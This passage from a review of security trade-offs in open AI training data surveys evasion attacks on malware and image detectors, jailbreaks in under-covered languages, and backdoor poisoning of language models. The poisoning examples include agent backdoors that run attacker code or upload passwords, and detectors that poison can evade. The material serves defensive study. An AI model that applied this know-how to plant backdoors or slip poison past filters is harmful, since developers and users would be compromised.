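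Experiments on Android malware have tested an attacker whose data is similar to the target's training data but not the same. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) built a program that learns to disguise malicious apps by adding pieces of code from harmless ones. They split each year's apps at random, trained the surrogate detector on one half and the target detector on the other, and tried the disguised apps on the target without further adjustment. When the two detectors had the same design and read the same features, such as the permissions an app requests, 59.4% of the malware got through. The result was the same when the surrogate's apps came from a different year. The share fell to 44.7% when the detectors used different types of model and to 42.5% when they read different features.

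In this experiment, the design of the detector mattered more than the age of the data. McFadden and colleagues never gave the attacker the target's half of the data, so their results don't show what those exact apps would have added. Both halves also came from one carefully assembled collection, and an attacker who gathers apps independently may get a poorer match.

An attacker can develop an attack using different pictures from those that trained the surrogate, and the choice of pictures seems to matter little. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) describes patterns that, when added to a picture, mislead CLIP, a type of model that connects pictures with text. Patterns developed on one public image collection succeeded 69.2% of the time in classification tests, compared with 65.4% for patterns developed on another. The choice of surrogate models had more influence.

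Publication can also reveal how a developer trained a model. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025) assume that an attacker can get the training data, since it usually comes from public sources. They used nine attacks and 181 image classifiers to test whether an attacker benefits from knowing that a developer has hardened the model against evasion.

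Knowing whether a target model is hardened helps an attacker, because attacks work better when the surrogate is hardened if the target is and ordinary if it is not. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, ordinary surrogates reduced the accuracy of ordinary targets by 49 percentage points more than the best hardened surrogate did. Against hardened targets, even the worst hardened surrogate reduced accuracy by 4.6 points more than the ordinary ones did. A developer who publishes the whole pipeline reveals whether the model is hardened, but one who publishes only the data may not.

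### Practising on public malware datasets

Malware datasets are a hard case for defenders of openness because criminals can use them to practise evading a detector. EMBER, a dataset from 2018, describes 1.1 million files, mostly Windows programs, using measurements such as their size and the outside functions they call. Its makers also released the program that takes the measurements, along with detectors trained on the data. Academic researchers use EMBER as a standard benchmark.

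In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, Košťál and Jureček (2026) used five programs that automatically alter malware to attack a detector trained on the EMBER dataset. Of the files the detector had originally caught, 98.35% evaded it after alteration in one collection and 92.20% in another. The researchers did not check whether the altered files still worked, and some may not. Several of the programs tested each change on the detector itself, so much of this success came from having the trained model, although anyone with the dataset could train a similar one.

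The leading commercial antivirus products mostly resisted the same files. Programs trained against EMBER did worse against these products than programs trained against other detectors. Košťál and Jureček also describe an earlier program that evaded EMBER 53.8% of the time but commercial products only 2.3% of the time, while random alterations evaded those products 11.7% of the time. The program had apparently learned quirks specific to EMBER. *On the Robustness of Malware Detectors to Adversarial Samples* (2024), an older experiment, likewise found that files altered to fool a model based on EMBER's measurements did not fully transfer to other detectors.

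The detector's age may explain part of its weakness. It missed 58% of the unaltered malware in one of the collections. A detector trained on EMBER2024, a successor dataset of 3.2 million newer files, caught 97.6% of that malware, and the altering programs had relatively little success against it. EMBER2024 is also public, so secrecy cannot explain the improvement. It includes 6,315 malicious files that at first escaped every scanner on VirusTotal. Both developers and attackers can study these files to find gaps in security products.

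Košťál and Jureček published their altered malware so that developers could train more robust detectors on it. An attacker can also use the same files to poison a detector's training data. When the researchers added some of the files to a detector's training data with false labels, so that they made up 0.5% of it, the evasion rate against the retrained detector rose from 26.1% to 92.8%. An attacker would still need a way to get the false labels into a developer's data.

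McFadden and colleagues tested how much detectors improve when trained on such attacks. They repeatedly attacked seven types of detector with full access to the models, added the malware that got through to the training data, and retrained. After 15 rounds, their attack succeeded only 9.9% of the time on average. But the detectors did worse on ordinary apps. Their score for the first month of testing, which reflects both missed malware and false alarms, fell from 80.4 to 74.8.

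The protection also depended on knowing which pieces of harmless code the attackers would use. In another test, the defenders trained against half of the available pieces, and attackers limited to the same half succeeded 8.7% of the time. When the attackers could use all the pieces, they succeeded 91.3% of the time. A defender who learns from a public collection of attacks should therefore expect to be safer against those attacks and close variants, but to need new examples as attackers change their methods.

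### Languages that safety training barely covers

Developers train chatbots to refuse some requests, such as those for instructions on building a weapon. A prompt that gets around this training is called a jailbreak. According to the studies that Zingg and colleagues review, jailbreaks succeed more often in languages that make up a small part of a model's training data, probably because models learn these languages well enough to answer a request but not well enough to recognise it as harmful. One of the studies supports this explanation. It examined the inner workings of models and found that the mechanism that produces a refusal is largely the same across languages, but that models are worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones outside English.

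An attacker could use published data to choose a language for requests that the model is trained to refuse. They would compare the number of documents in each language in the main corpus with the number of examples in that language in the data that teaches the model to refuse. A language with two million web pages and a dozen refusals would be a good candidate. A language with hardly any web pages would be less useful, because the model might not understand the request or answer it competently. The attacker therefore needs both datasets, and a developer may release only one.

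Zingg and colleagues say only that this analysis could save an attacker effort, and it may not save much. Anyone can translate a forbidden request into fifty languages and see which versions the chatbot answers, and the size of each language's Wikipedia already roughly indicates how much text in that language a model has seen. The developer can do the same counting and fill the gaps whether or not it publishes the dataset, and the studies found that safety examples in more languages reduce the problem. If the dataset is public, speakers of a neglected language can also point out the gap.

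### Choosing poison that a known detector will miss

A poisoner, by contrast, has to get data past whatever filters and detectors the developer uses. Several studies cited by Zingg and colleagues indicate that an attacker who knows how a filter works can design poison to evade it. For example, a poisoner could keep rewriting a page until Olmo 3's public quality classifier gave it a high score.

Such rewriting hardly helped the planted comments, which were only a small part of each page. Someone who writes the entire page would have much more text to change. Keeping the filter secret might not stop them if the corpus is public, because they could compare the corpus with the Common Crawl archives it came from and train a classifier to predict which pages the filter keeps.

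Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, measured what happens when the attacker can read a detector's code. Their attacker changes only labels, as a dishonest annotator could. The attacker plants a backdoor by choosing and relabelling 1,500 of the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10. When a faint wave pattern covers a picture of a dog, the trained model classifies it as a cat 94.7% of the time, compared with 6.1% for a model trained on correct labels.

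The defender tries to find the false labels before training. One check compares each picture with the 20 pictures most similar to it and counts how many have a different label. Another computes an average for each class and looks for pictures that are closer to the average of some other class. Both measure similarity with a public image model that has never seen the labels. Against an attacker who ignored the checks, the class averages worked better. After the defender used them to select and delete 2,728 pictures and then retrained, the backdoor worked about 24% of the time, compared with about 54% when the defender used the neighbour check.

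Dey and Islam then gave the attacker the defender's scoring code and image model, and let the attacker relabel only pictures that would not get a suspicious score from the class-average check. That check now found 1.4% of the false labels, while the cruder neighbour check found 58.5% of them. The neighbour check is hard to evade because its score is a count out of 20, and with only 21 possible values the attacker has little room for fine adjustment. At the same limit on suspicion, the attacker could place 579 false labels that escaped the class-average check but only 5 that escaped the neighbour check.

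However, the plausible false labels that evaded the check made a much weaker backdoor, which would have worked less than 30% of the time even if the defender had deleted nothing. After the defender deleted 5% of the data and retrained, it worked 24.2% of the time, about as often as the backdoor of an attacker who ignored the check. When the classes were trucks and deer instead of dogs and cats, no truck passed for an ordinary deer under the neighbour check. An attacker who stayed within the check's normal threshold succeeded 0.2% of the time, compared with 99.9% without that restriction.

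Publishing the data helps this attacker because computing either score requires the other pictures, whether to find a picture's neighbours or to calculate a class average. But the attacker also needs to know which check the defender will run, and a developer can release a dataset while keeping a detector private. The experiment used one small image collection, and its attacker could choose which labels to change but not their new values, so a more capable attacker might do better. Web text has no such labels, and the experiment does not show how well a poisoner could adapt to a detector for documents.

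### Attacks without the data

Attackers who know nothing about the training data already do well. For chatbots, Zingg and colleagues report high success rates in many cases for jailbreaks that use only prompts and the model's answers. For malware, McFadden and colleagues let their attacker submit altered versions of each app to the target up to 20 times, learning only whether the target classified it as malicious. Over 1,764 combinations of surrogate and target, this feedback raised the average success rate from 43.3% to 78.8%. Even with a surrogate that differed from the target in design, features and training year, the attacker succeeded 73.0% of the time, more than the best-matched surrogate achieved without feedback.

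Published weights help an attacker far more than published data does. When the attacker had the target's own weights, both attacks on the deepfake detectors succeeded more than 99% of the time. With only a single surrogate model, they succeeded 7.2% and 19.5% of the time on average. For language models, Zingg and colleagues add that anyone with the weights can cheaply train away the model's refusals, and that attacks developed on an open model sometimes transfer to closed ones. Much of what researchers know about the weaknesses of closed models comes from studying open ones.

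Zingg and colleagues surveyed how developers release language models and found no notable model with published data and secret weights. Someone attacking a fully open model can use the model itself instead of training a surrogate. For evasion, the dataset is mainly useful against a closed model trained on public data, and only if the attacker knows or guesses which data.

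## How corpus size affects the harm and the hiding of manipulated data

A few hundred poisoned documents among billions may be too few to change a model, or too few for anyone to find. People call both effects dilution, even though the second helps the attacker rather than the developer. If adding clean data weakened poison as fast as it hid the poison, large corpora would be fairly safe, because poison too scarce to find would also be too scarce to do harm. The fourth premise of the case against openness therefore describes a real threat only if poison keeps its effect as the corpus grows.

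### How much poison a backdoor needs

Researchers used to describe how much data an attacker could poison as a share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, the attacker would have to plant 260 million poisoned tokens, which few could manage. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the data or only a fixed number of documents.

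The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Each corpus contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random. Each poisoned document had a snippet of ordinary text, then a trigger, then several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger. Larger models were trained on more clean text, at the common ratio of 20 tokens per parameter.

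To test the backdoor, Souly and colleagues added the trigger to 300 prompts and measured the rise in the output's perplexity, or unpredictability. A rise of 50 meant noticeably garbled text. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed at every size with 100.

| Model size | Usual training tokens | Share of tokens in 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
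| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

Larger models tend to learn more from each example, which might have offset the effect of the extra clean text. To check, the researchers also trained the two smallest models on half and double the usual amount of text, and the backdoor worked about as well. This is probably because clean text never contains the trigger, so adding more of it gives the model no examples of the trigger without the backdoor behavior.

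A second set of experiments used a backdoor that makes the model switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, a 6.9-billion-parameter model whose developer had released copies from many stages of training. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%, and again the success rate depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen. The model needed more poisoned samples when many of them were in the same batch, the group of examples used for one adjustment of the weights. The researchers suspect the number of separate adjustments matters too.

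They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts an existing model. They taught Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present, and increasing the total data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. For the German backdoor in OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80% at both of those sizes. Clean data did have a slight effect, which they summarised for Llama in a fitted formula:

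success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

Here n is the number of training examples and β is the number that are poisoned. According to the formula, a 60% success rate takes about 20 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 23 in a dataset of 100,000. Souly and colleagues caution that other formulas could fit the results about as well. Their formula for Pythia doesn't include dataset size.

### Whether the backdoor survives further training

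Training on clean data after the poisoned data can weaken a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues continued training Pythia on clean text, the German backdoor faded slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had inserted it. When they put all the poisoned data at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards removed nearly all of the effect.

Training aimed at the planted behaviour worked much faster. In the poisoned GPT-3.5-turbo models, training on 100 German questions with English answers was enough to reduce the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. Similar training reduced it almost to zero in Pythia. A developer's safety training would naturally correct a backdoor that unlocks forbidden answers, but it might never correct one whose effect the developer did not expect.

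Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only simple behaviours and did not show that a backdoor survives the realistic training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They also inserted their documents directly into the training data. A curation pipeline might well have rejected pages that end in hundreds of random tokens.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) addressed the first two limits, though with models of at most 4 billion parameters. They trained each model on 100 billion tokens, then used only clean data to turn it into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run an attacker's program. Most of their tests used a poisoning rate of 0.1%, or about 500,000 documents.

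One trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which might occur on that company's machines. The researchers gave the finished agent 32 attempts at each request and counted the attack as successful if any attempt included the malicious command. By this measure, the attack worked for 92.7% of requests in the largest model, 51.9% in the middle one and 13.1% in the smallest. All three were trained on the same amount of poisoned and clean text, so the larger models were more vulnerable. Hu and colleagues expect this to hold for much larger commercial models, but could not afford to test it.

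A trigger made of rare punctuation marks worked much less well. In the largest model, it succeeded for 20.0% of requests at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, for 0.8% at 0.01%, and for 1.4% at 0.0005%, which is 2,500 documents. Hu and colleagues attribute the slight rise at the lowest rate to chance, because they trained only one model at each of the lower rates. The corpus stayed the same size, so the number and share of poisoned documents fell together, and the experiment can't show which mattered. But 2,500 documents, ten times as many as made a 13-billion-parameter model produce gibberish, hardly planted this more complicated behaviour, so an attacker can't count on 250 documents for every purpose.

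Fine-tuning experiments also suggest a threshold number of poisoned examples, which depends on the behaviour being taught. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter agent to upload the user's passwords when the system date was in 2026. They varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately across 161 training runs. The backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up 49% of the data, and it became common from about 1,000. They varied the clean data only fourfold, so this is a weak test of whether more clean data dilutes the poison.

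In these runs, clean examples affected how often models misbehaved without the trigger. Among successfully poisoned models, 31 of the 36 trained on at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones misbehaved on no more than 2% of requests without the trigger, compared with only 7 of the 27 trained on more poisoned examples than clean ones. An attacker therefore benefits from some clean data, because a model that misbehaves without the trigger soon attracts attention.

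An attack's success also depends on which examples are poisoned. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) varied only this choice, keeping the model, the clean data and the number of poisoned examples fixed. The attack's success rate ranged from 3% to 80%. Most experiments choose the poisoned examples at random, so an attacker who selects them carefully may need fewer than published thresholds suggest.

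### Where clean data does weaken the poison

A backdoor avoids competition with clean data because its trigger is absent from ordinary text. An attacker who wants to make a model worse in general has no such advantage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much random corruption raises a language model's perplexity on clean text compared with an uncorrupted model. The increase roughly followed a power law:

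Δ ≈ C × ε^a

Here Δ is the relative increase in perplexity, ε is the poisoning rate, and C and a are constants fitted to the results. If an attacker plants a fixed amount of poison and the developer then collects ten times as much data, ε falls to about a tenth and the damage shrinks by a factor of 10^a. If a were 1, a tenth of the damage would remain. The fitted value of a was not a whole number and changed with model size and training length, so adding clean data does not reduce the damage at one fixed rate.

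The share of poisoned data also matters to an attacker who wants an image classifier to misjudge one particular picture without any trigger. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied attacks that make invisible changes to training pictures and leave their labels correct. Training stops changing a model's weights when the pulls of all the examples cancel out. To hold the weights where the attacker wants them, the poisoned pictures must offset the pull of the clean ones, so each target requires a minimum share of poison.

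Xu and colleagues usually poisoned 1% of the data, or 500 of the 50,000 pictures in CIFAR-10. In 900 attacks on pictures of planes, the average success rate was 79%. About 59% of the attacks succeeded in every trial, while 17% succeeded less than 40% of the time. An attacker who can mismatch pictures and descriptions may need to poison a much smaller share. When Carlini and colleagues tested poisoning of LAION-400M, it worked for most targets with 0.00025% of the data.

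In some cases, clean data even strengthens a backdoor. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, told a language model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy, fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists, still answered everyone in English. But when the researchers added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users, the fine-tuned model answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

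They explain this by what the model can tell apart. In the poisoned lists, the name Michael always occurs together with the task of continuing numbers, so the model attributes the hidden preference for German to the task. Clean lists show that the task alone does not go with German, which leaves the name. In a simplified statistical model, the fraction of the trait that reaches ordinary conversations with Michael is:

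L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q × m))

Here p is the number of poisoned examples, m is the number of clean examples, and q is how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The model's resistance to changing what it associates with the task and with the name is a and c, respectively. With the researchers' illustrative values of 50 for a and 1,500 for c, 5,000 poisoned lists alone give L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean lists raises L to 0.76, while adding unrelated clean data leaves it at 0.03.

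The experimental results match the formula on this last point, since replacing the clean lists with general instruction data produced no German answers. The effect also weakened when batches contained fewer than one poisoned example on average. A few hundred poisoned documents in a web corpus would be that scarce, and Clarke and colleagues did not test training from scratch.

They also cite work in which clean data reduced the effect. Backdoors planted by poisoning people's ratings of a chatbot's answers failed when less than about 5% of the ratings were poisoned. In another experiment, hidden preferences like the one for German nearly disappeared when a quarter of the data came from an unbiased model. The main tests of Phantom Transfer, an attack that also relies on hidden signals, used only poisoned data. A large corpus therefore protects against some kinds of poisoning, but developers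 cannot rely on it to stop a backdoor with a simple trigger.

### Finding 250 documents among a billion

Suppose that a corpus of one billion documents contains 250 poisoned ones, and that a detector catches 99% of poisoned documents with a false positive rate of 0.1%. The detector finds about 248 of the poisoned documents. It also flags a thousandth of the clean ones, which is about one million. Its precision, the share of flagged documents that are really poisoned, is therefore:

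248 ÷ (248 + 1,000,000) ≈ 0.025%

About one in every 4,000 flagged documents would be poisoned. For half of the flagged documents to be poisoned, the detector could raise only 248 false alarms among a billion clean documents, a false positive rate of about 2.5 in ten million. The table shows how this changes with corpus size when the number of poisoned documents stays at 250. The last row uses the size of Olmo 3's final mix.

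| Documents in corpus | False alarms | Precision | False positive rate for half the flags to be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,000 | 20% | 2.5 in ten thousand |
| 1 billion | 1 million | 0.025% | 2.5 in ten million |
| 3.87 billion | 3.87 million | 0.006% | 0.6 in ten million |

Even confirming that a detector was this accurate would be hard. By a standard statistical rule, a tester would have to run it on 12 million documents without a false alarm to be 95% confident that its false-alarm rate was below 2.5 in ten million. The tester would also have to know that all 12 million documents were clean.

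Detectors often do worse on the web than in tests. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) describes detectors of machine-written text that were set to flag 1% of the human-written text in a benchmark. They flagged more than 1% of web pages from before machine-written text was common. The errors clustered on particular websites, apparently because the detectors were reacting to page templates.

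Clustering also limits how much a second detector can help. If a second detector had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would reduce the million false alarms to 1,000 and keep 245 of the poisoned documents, for a precision of about 20%. But if the same odd page templates confuse both detectors, most of the false alarms will remain.

An experiment by Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, shows both kinds of dilution at once. They fine-tuned a model to encourage users with extreme views to commit violence that would benefit a particular politician. In each of three runs, the model saw poisoned conversations about 48,000 times, but the number of ordinary conversations increased with each run. Another language model then rated how worrying 100 random conversations from each dataset were. The last column of the table gives the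 precision calculated for the second and third runs, assuming the rater's error rates stayed the same as in the first.

| Share poisoned | Planted behaviour appeared | Top-rated conversations that were poisoned | Expected precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 61.5% | 5 of 7 (71%) | – |
| 6.25% | 64.5% | 3 of 5 (60%) | 54% |
| 3.125% | 55.5% | 1 of 3 (33%) | 36% |

The differences in the second column are small enough to be due to chance. Precision fell about as much as expected from the arithmetic, although the close match is partly luck because so few conversations were flagged. The shares of poisoned data are thousands of times higher than those in a web corpus, where a random sample of 100 documents would almost certainly contain no poison.

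### Deleting without identifying

A developer could avoid the work of checking for false alarms by deleting every flagged document. In the example, that would remove 0.1% of the corpus, a trivial loss for a team that already discards most of the pages it collects. Only two or three poisoned documents would remain. To have 250 left after such a filter, an attacker would need to get about 25,000 into the data.

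For removing poison, a detector's false positive rate therefore matters much less than the share of poison it catches. Hu and colleagues think filters would need to catch nearly all of the poison. Catching 99% is a demanding assumption, because the attacker chooses the poison and may know the detector. If the false positives cluster, deleting flagged text could also remove whole websites or types of text that the developer wants to keep.

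Deleting the flagged documents doesn't work when they are the ones the developer wants. *How Should We Model the Probability of a Language?* (2026) gives the example of a program that searches 100 billion web documents for 10,000 in a rare language. With a false positive rate of 0.01%, it finds 9,900 of them along with 10 million in other languages, which makes the collection unusable. The same problem affects anyone trying to expose an attack, trace the attacker, or warn developers that have already trained on the data, because they need to know which documents are poisoned.

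### Grouping documents that share something

The calculation so far assumes that the detector judges each document separately. But a model learns a backdoor from repetition, so the poisoned documents must have something in common. *TraceGuard* (2026) argues mathematically that if an attack succeeds, at least one pattern must occur in several poisoned samples, and those samples must together change what the model learns. A defender can therefore look for the pattern instead of the individual documents.

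Suppose all 250 poisoned documents contain the same invented word, which appears nowhere else in the corpus. The defender lists every rare string, groups the documents by the rare strings they contain, and counts how many in each group the detector flags. In the poisoned group, the detector flags about 248 of 250. It would flag an average of one document across four clean groups of the same size. If its errors are independent, the chance that it flags ten or more documents in a given clean group is less than one in a trillion, so the defender should see no false alarms at that threshold even among 100 million groups.

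This is a large improvement from the same imperfect detector, but it depends on the detector's errors being independent. Many strings on the web, such as product codes and the standard text of a small website, occur in a few hundred documents. If a template causes false alarms, the detector may flag nearly every page that shares it. The defender would then have to inspect some groups by hand, though far fewer than a million documents.

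Grouping documents by rare strings fails when the trigger is ordinary. Hu and colleagues used many different file paths as triggers, and the backdoor worked just as well for paths that were not in the poison. They also wrote most of the effective poison as varied prose, such as forum answers and software notes, without a fixed layout to search for. They conclude that filters looking for known patterns or anomalies would have little to detect. However, all their documents directed the agent to an attacker's web address, so a defender could group documents by address. This would also turn up the many legitimate installation instructions that people copy from site to site.

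The German number lists are even harder to detect. They share the name Michael, but so do many innocent documents, and a reader would see nothing wrong with the lists. Training a model on the suspicious group alone would not reveal the problem either, because the lists had no effect until the researchers added clean ones. Hu and colleagues also cite an attack whose trigger never appears in the corpus. If the poison is an opinion, such as praise for one company over another, sincere people may write documents with the same pattern.

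### Size and openness

None of these calculations depends on whether outsiders can read the corpus. The same detector would raise the same million false alarms on a secret crawl of a billion pages with 250 poisoned documents, and a backdoor planted there should work as well as in a published crawl. A small published dataset is much easier to check. The fourth premise is therefore an objection to training on very large collections of strangers' text, which closed developers also do. Souly and colleagues also point out that as a corpus grows, attackers have more places to plant documents, while the number they need stays roughly constant.

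Publishing a corpus affects what attackers and defenders can calculate. An attacker with the corpus can count how often a possible trigger occurs and choose one common enough to avoid notice. They can also rehearse the attack. The selection method that Muhamed and colleagues developed needs a few hundred trial runs, each mixing a different set of poisoned examples with clean data, and it would presumably work best with the clean data that the developer will use. Defenders need the whole corpus to group documents by shared strings, because a sample of one document in a thousand would probably contain at most one of the 250 poisoned documents. Outsiders can run that search only if the developer has published the corpus.

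## Finding manipulated documents by their content

Grouping documents by a shared string narrows the search, but the defender still needs a detector to score the documents in each group. Different detectors measure how a document is formatted, how predictable its wording is, how a language model rates it, where it lies among a model's internal representations, how strongly it changes a trained model, or whether its claims agree with a trusted source. A detector finds poison only if the attacker's text differs from ordinary text in the property the detector measures.

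### What it costs to read a billion documents

Papers on detectors rarely report how much computation they would need to scan a web corpus, but it can be roughly estimated. If documents average 1,000 tokens, a billion of them contain a trillion tokens. A neural network needs about two arithmetic operations per parameter to read a token, and about three times as many to calculate how training on that token would change its weights. A modern GPU, the kind of processor that runs AI models, performs perhaps 400 trillion useful operations a second. The table applies these assumptions to a filter with 200 million parameters and to larger models with 8 billion.

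| Detector | What it assumes about poison | GPU-hours per billion documents |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on length, symbols and repetition | It is badly formatted | None (ordinary processors are enough) |
| Small quality classifier or perplexity filter | It reads like poor or unlikely text | 300 |
| Language model as judge | A careful reader could notice it | 11,000 |
| Outliers among internal representations | It forms a group of its own | 11,000, after training a model |
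| Influence estimates | Each example changes the model unusually strongly | 33,000, after training a model |
| Check against a knowledge base | It contradicts recorded facts | 11,000 or more, to extract the claims |

At $2 per GPU-hour, the judge would cost about $22,000, plus the cost of processing its instructions and generating its verdicts. Training a model of the same size, 8 billion parameters, on the same text would take about 33,000 GPU-hours, so judging every document once costs about a third as much. A large developer can easily afford this. Volunteers who want to check a published corpus might have to run the cheap filters on everything and the expensive ones on a small part.

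### Filters for poor quality

Developers already run rules and quality classifiers on everything they collect, so poison that looks like bad writing may disappear without anyone looking for it. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) created poison of this kind. They wanted to give the owner of a dataset a way to prove that someone had trained a model on it. The owner picks a random secret prompt and a random secret response, then plants texts that teach a model to give the response even though the secret never appears in the corpus. To write such a text, a program searches for a string of tokens x that maximises

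cos(∇L(secret), ∇L(x))

Here L is the model's loss, and ∇L describes how training on a text would change the model's weights. Training on a string with a cosine near 1 changes the weights in almost the same direction as training on the secret would. A model with 1.4 billion parameters learned the secret even though less than 0.005% of its training tokens were poisoned.

Anyone searching the corpus for the secret would have found nothing, but the poisoned texts were easy to spot because they consisted of disconnected words, such as "fulfil to a better the way to the authoritative East". A quality classifier from NVIDIA rated all of them as low quality. However, Bouaziz and colleagues had not tried to disguise the texts, and they do not report how much clean text the classifier would also have rejected.

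They also propose filtering by perplexity. A language model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it, and the perplexity of a document with n tokens is

exp(−(1/n) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

If the model gives every token a probability of one in 40, the perplexity is 40. Long runs of random tokens score far higher, so a perplexity filter should catch poison like the gibberish that Souly and colleagues planted. *Winter Soldier* reports an average perplexity of 8.6 for its poison but no figure for clean text, so it is hard to tell how well the filter would separate the two.

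Perplexity is an average, so a short trigger in ordinary prose barely affects it. In a 500-token document with a perplexity of 40, replacing one token with a trigger to which the model assigns a probability of one in a million raises the perplexity only to about 41.

### Poison that reads well

In January 2026 a group of activists launched Poison Fountain, a web service for sabotaging AI training. They say on its website that they want to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems" (Landymore, 2026, *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*). Participating website owners forward requests from AI crawlers to the service, which generates a new piece of text or code for each one.

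Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected 2,000 responses from it for *Anti-AI in the Wild*, a study from the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany. Three people checked a sample of 322 for errors and found defects in 66.5% of the code samples and 69.6% of the text samples. Most of the defective samples had broken logic, and many misused a real programming function or stated an invented fact. One fluent sports report described a baseball game involving the "Fort Worth Astros", a team that does not exist.

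The researchers then put the code through the public curation pipeline of StarCoder2, a model that writes software. The pipeline kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code and 95.0% of unfiltered code from GitHub. Of the checked samples that passed, 65.2% were defective, only slightly less than before filtering. The filters test whether a file has the form of source code, and 99.7% of Poison Fountain's code was syntactically valid.

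Looking for invented function names would not have helped either. Among Python files that use the language's standard library, 3.4% of those from Poison Fountain referred to a name that does not exist, compared with 3.8% of real files. To catch the broken logic, a developer would have to work out what each program is meant to do and test whether it works. The StarCoder2 result also depends on someone uploading the code to a site like GitHub, because the pipeline collects code from repositories, not web pages. At least one activist tool uploads it automatically.

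For text, the result depended on the filtering pipeline. The next table shows the share of documents that passed the filters used to build three web corpora: FineWeb, DCLM and the older C4. Nepenthes and Iocaine are crawler traps, programs that generate endless linked pages to waste a crawler's time.

| Material | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
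| Nepenthes pages, imitating web text | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Iocaine pages | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Raw Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

Raw Common Crawl pages did badly partly because only 28.1% of them were in English. The comparison with real documentation is more useful, because most of Poison Fountain's text imitates documentation. Most of the poison that the filters removed broke one rule, that most words must contain a letter, and real documentation broke it even more often. None of the pipelines removed Poison Fountain's text for its errors.

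More sophisticated filters were less likely to remove Poison Fountain's text than real web pages. The poison's median perplexity was 31, compared with 42 for FineWeb, so a filter that removes unpredictable text would remove more of the real pages. When Zhang and colleagues applied DCLM's quality classifier by itself, 42.6% of the poison scored high enough to keep, compared with 11.2% of real English pages from the crawl.

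Small changes in format could matter more than content. One blogger had built a crawler trap whose nonsense often passed FineWeb's filters. When the researchers rebuilt its page format and filled it with their own nonsense, 91.9% of the pages passed. Without the full stop at the end of each paragraph, only 16.4% did.

They also compared poison from three published attacks with its clean counterparts, and the survival rates never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points. One attack used film reviews with a rare word as the trigger, and the only loss there was 3.4 points, caused by a perplexity filter.

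Very little of this material has reached a corpus so far. From January to June 2026, Common Crawl saved 564 distinct documents from three sites run by the tools' developers, and only 14 came from Poison Fountain. FineWeb's latest data is from June 2025, so only the Nepenthes site could appear in it. The researchers searched two of FineWeb's crawls, which contain more than 443 million documents, and found one Nepenthes page. They did not train a model on any of the tools' output. Poison Fountain is meant to cause general damage, which depends on the share of corrupted data, and 14 documents among billions are far too few for that.

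### Checking meaning and facts

A language model can look for errors that a format rule would miss, but so far the results are poor. Zhang and colleagues gave six language models the same instructions that three human checkers had used. The models' agreement with the human verdicts ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. The three checkers agreed with one another at 0.92.

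Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, tested detectors on a different threat, in which a company fine-tunes a chatbot on questions and answers from its users and one user tries to make it reveal what the others asked. The attacker contributes examples in which the answer to a request such as "Please provide a question about (math/linear algebra/matrices)" is a question. With 50 such examples, one model reproduced 8.84% of other users' questions almost word for word, up from 2.38%.

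The detectors had to find 100 poisoned examples among 5,140. The best one learns what normal text looks like and flags text that differs. Given only the answers, it found 39% of the poisoned examples, and 37% of the examples it flagged were poisoned. Five of the ten combinations of method and text found no poisoned examples.

A language model that judged each example for relevance, safety and privacy found 4.1% of the poisoned examples. Only 1.7% of the examples it flagged were poisoned, slightly below the 1.9% expected from picking at random. Each poisoned example was a harmless question about mathematics, so the model had little reason to flag it. Grouping the examples by shared wording would probably have exposed them, because all the attacker's requests followed one template, but a more careful attacker could vary the wording.

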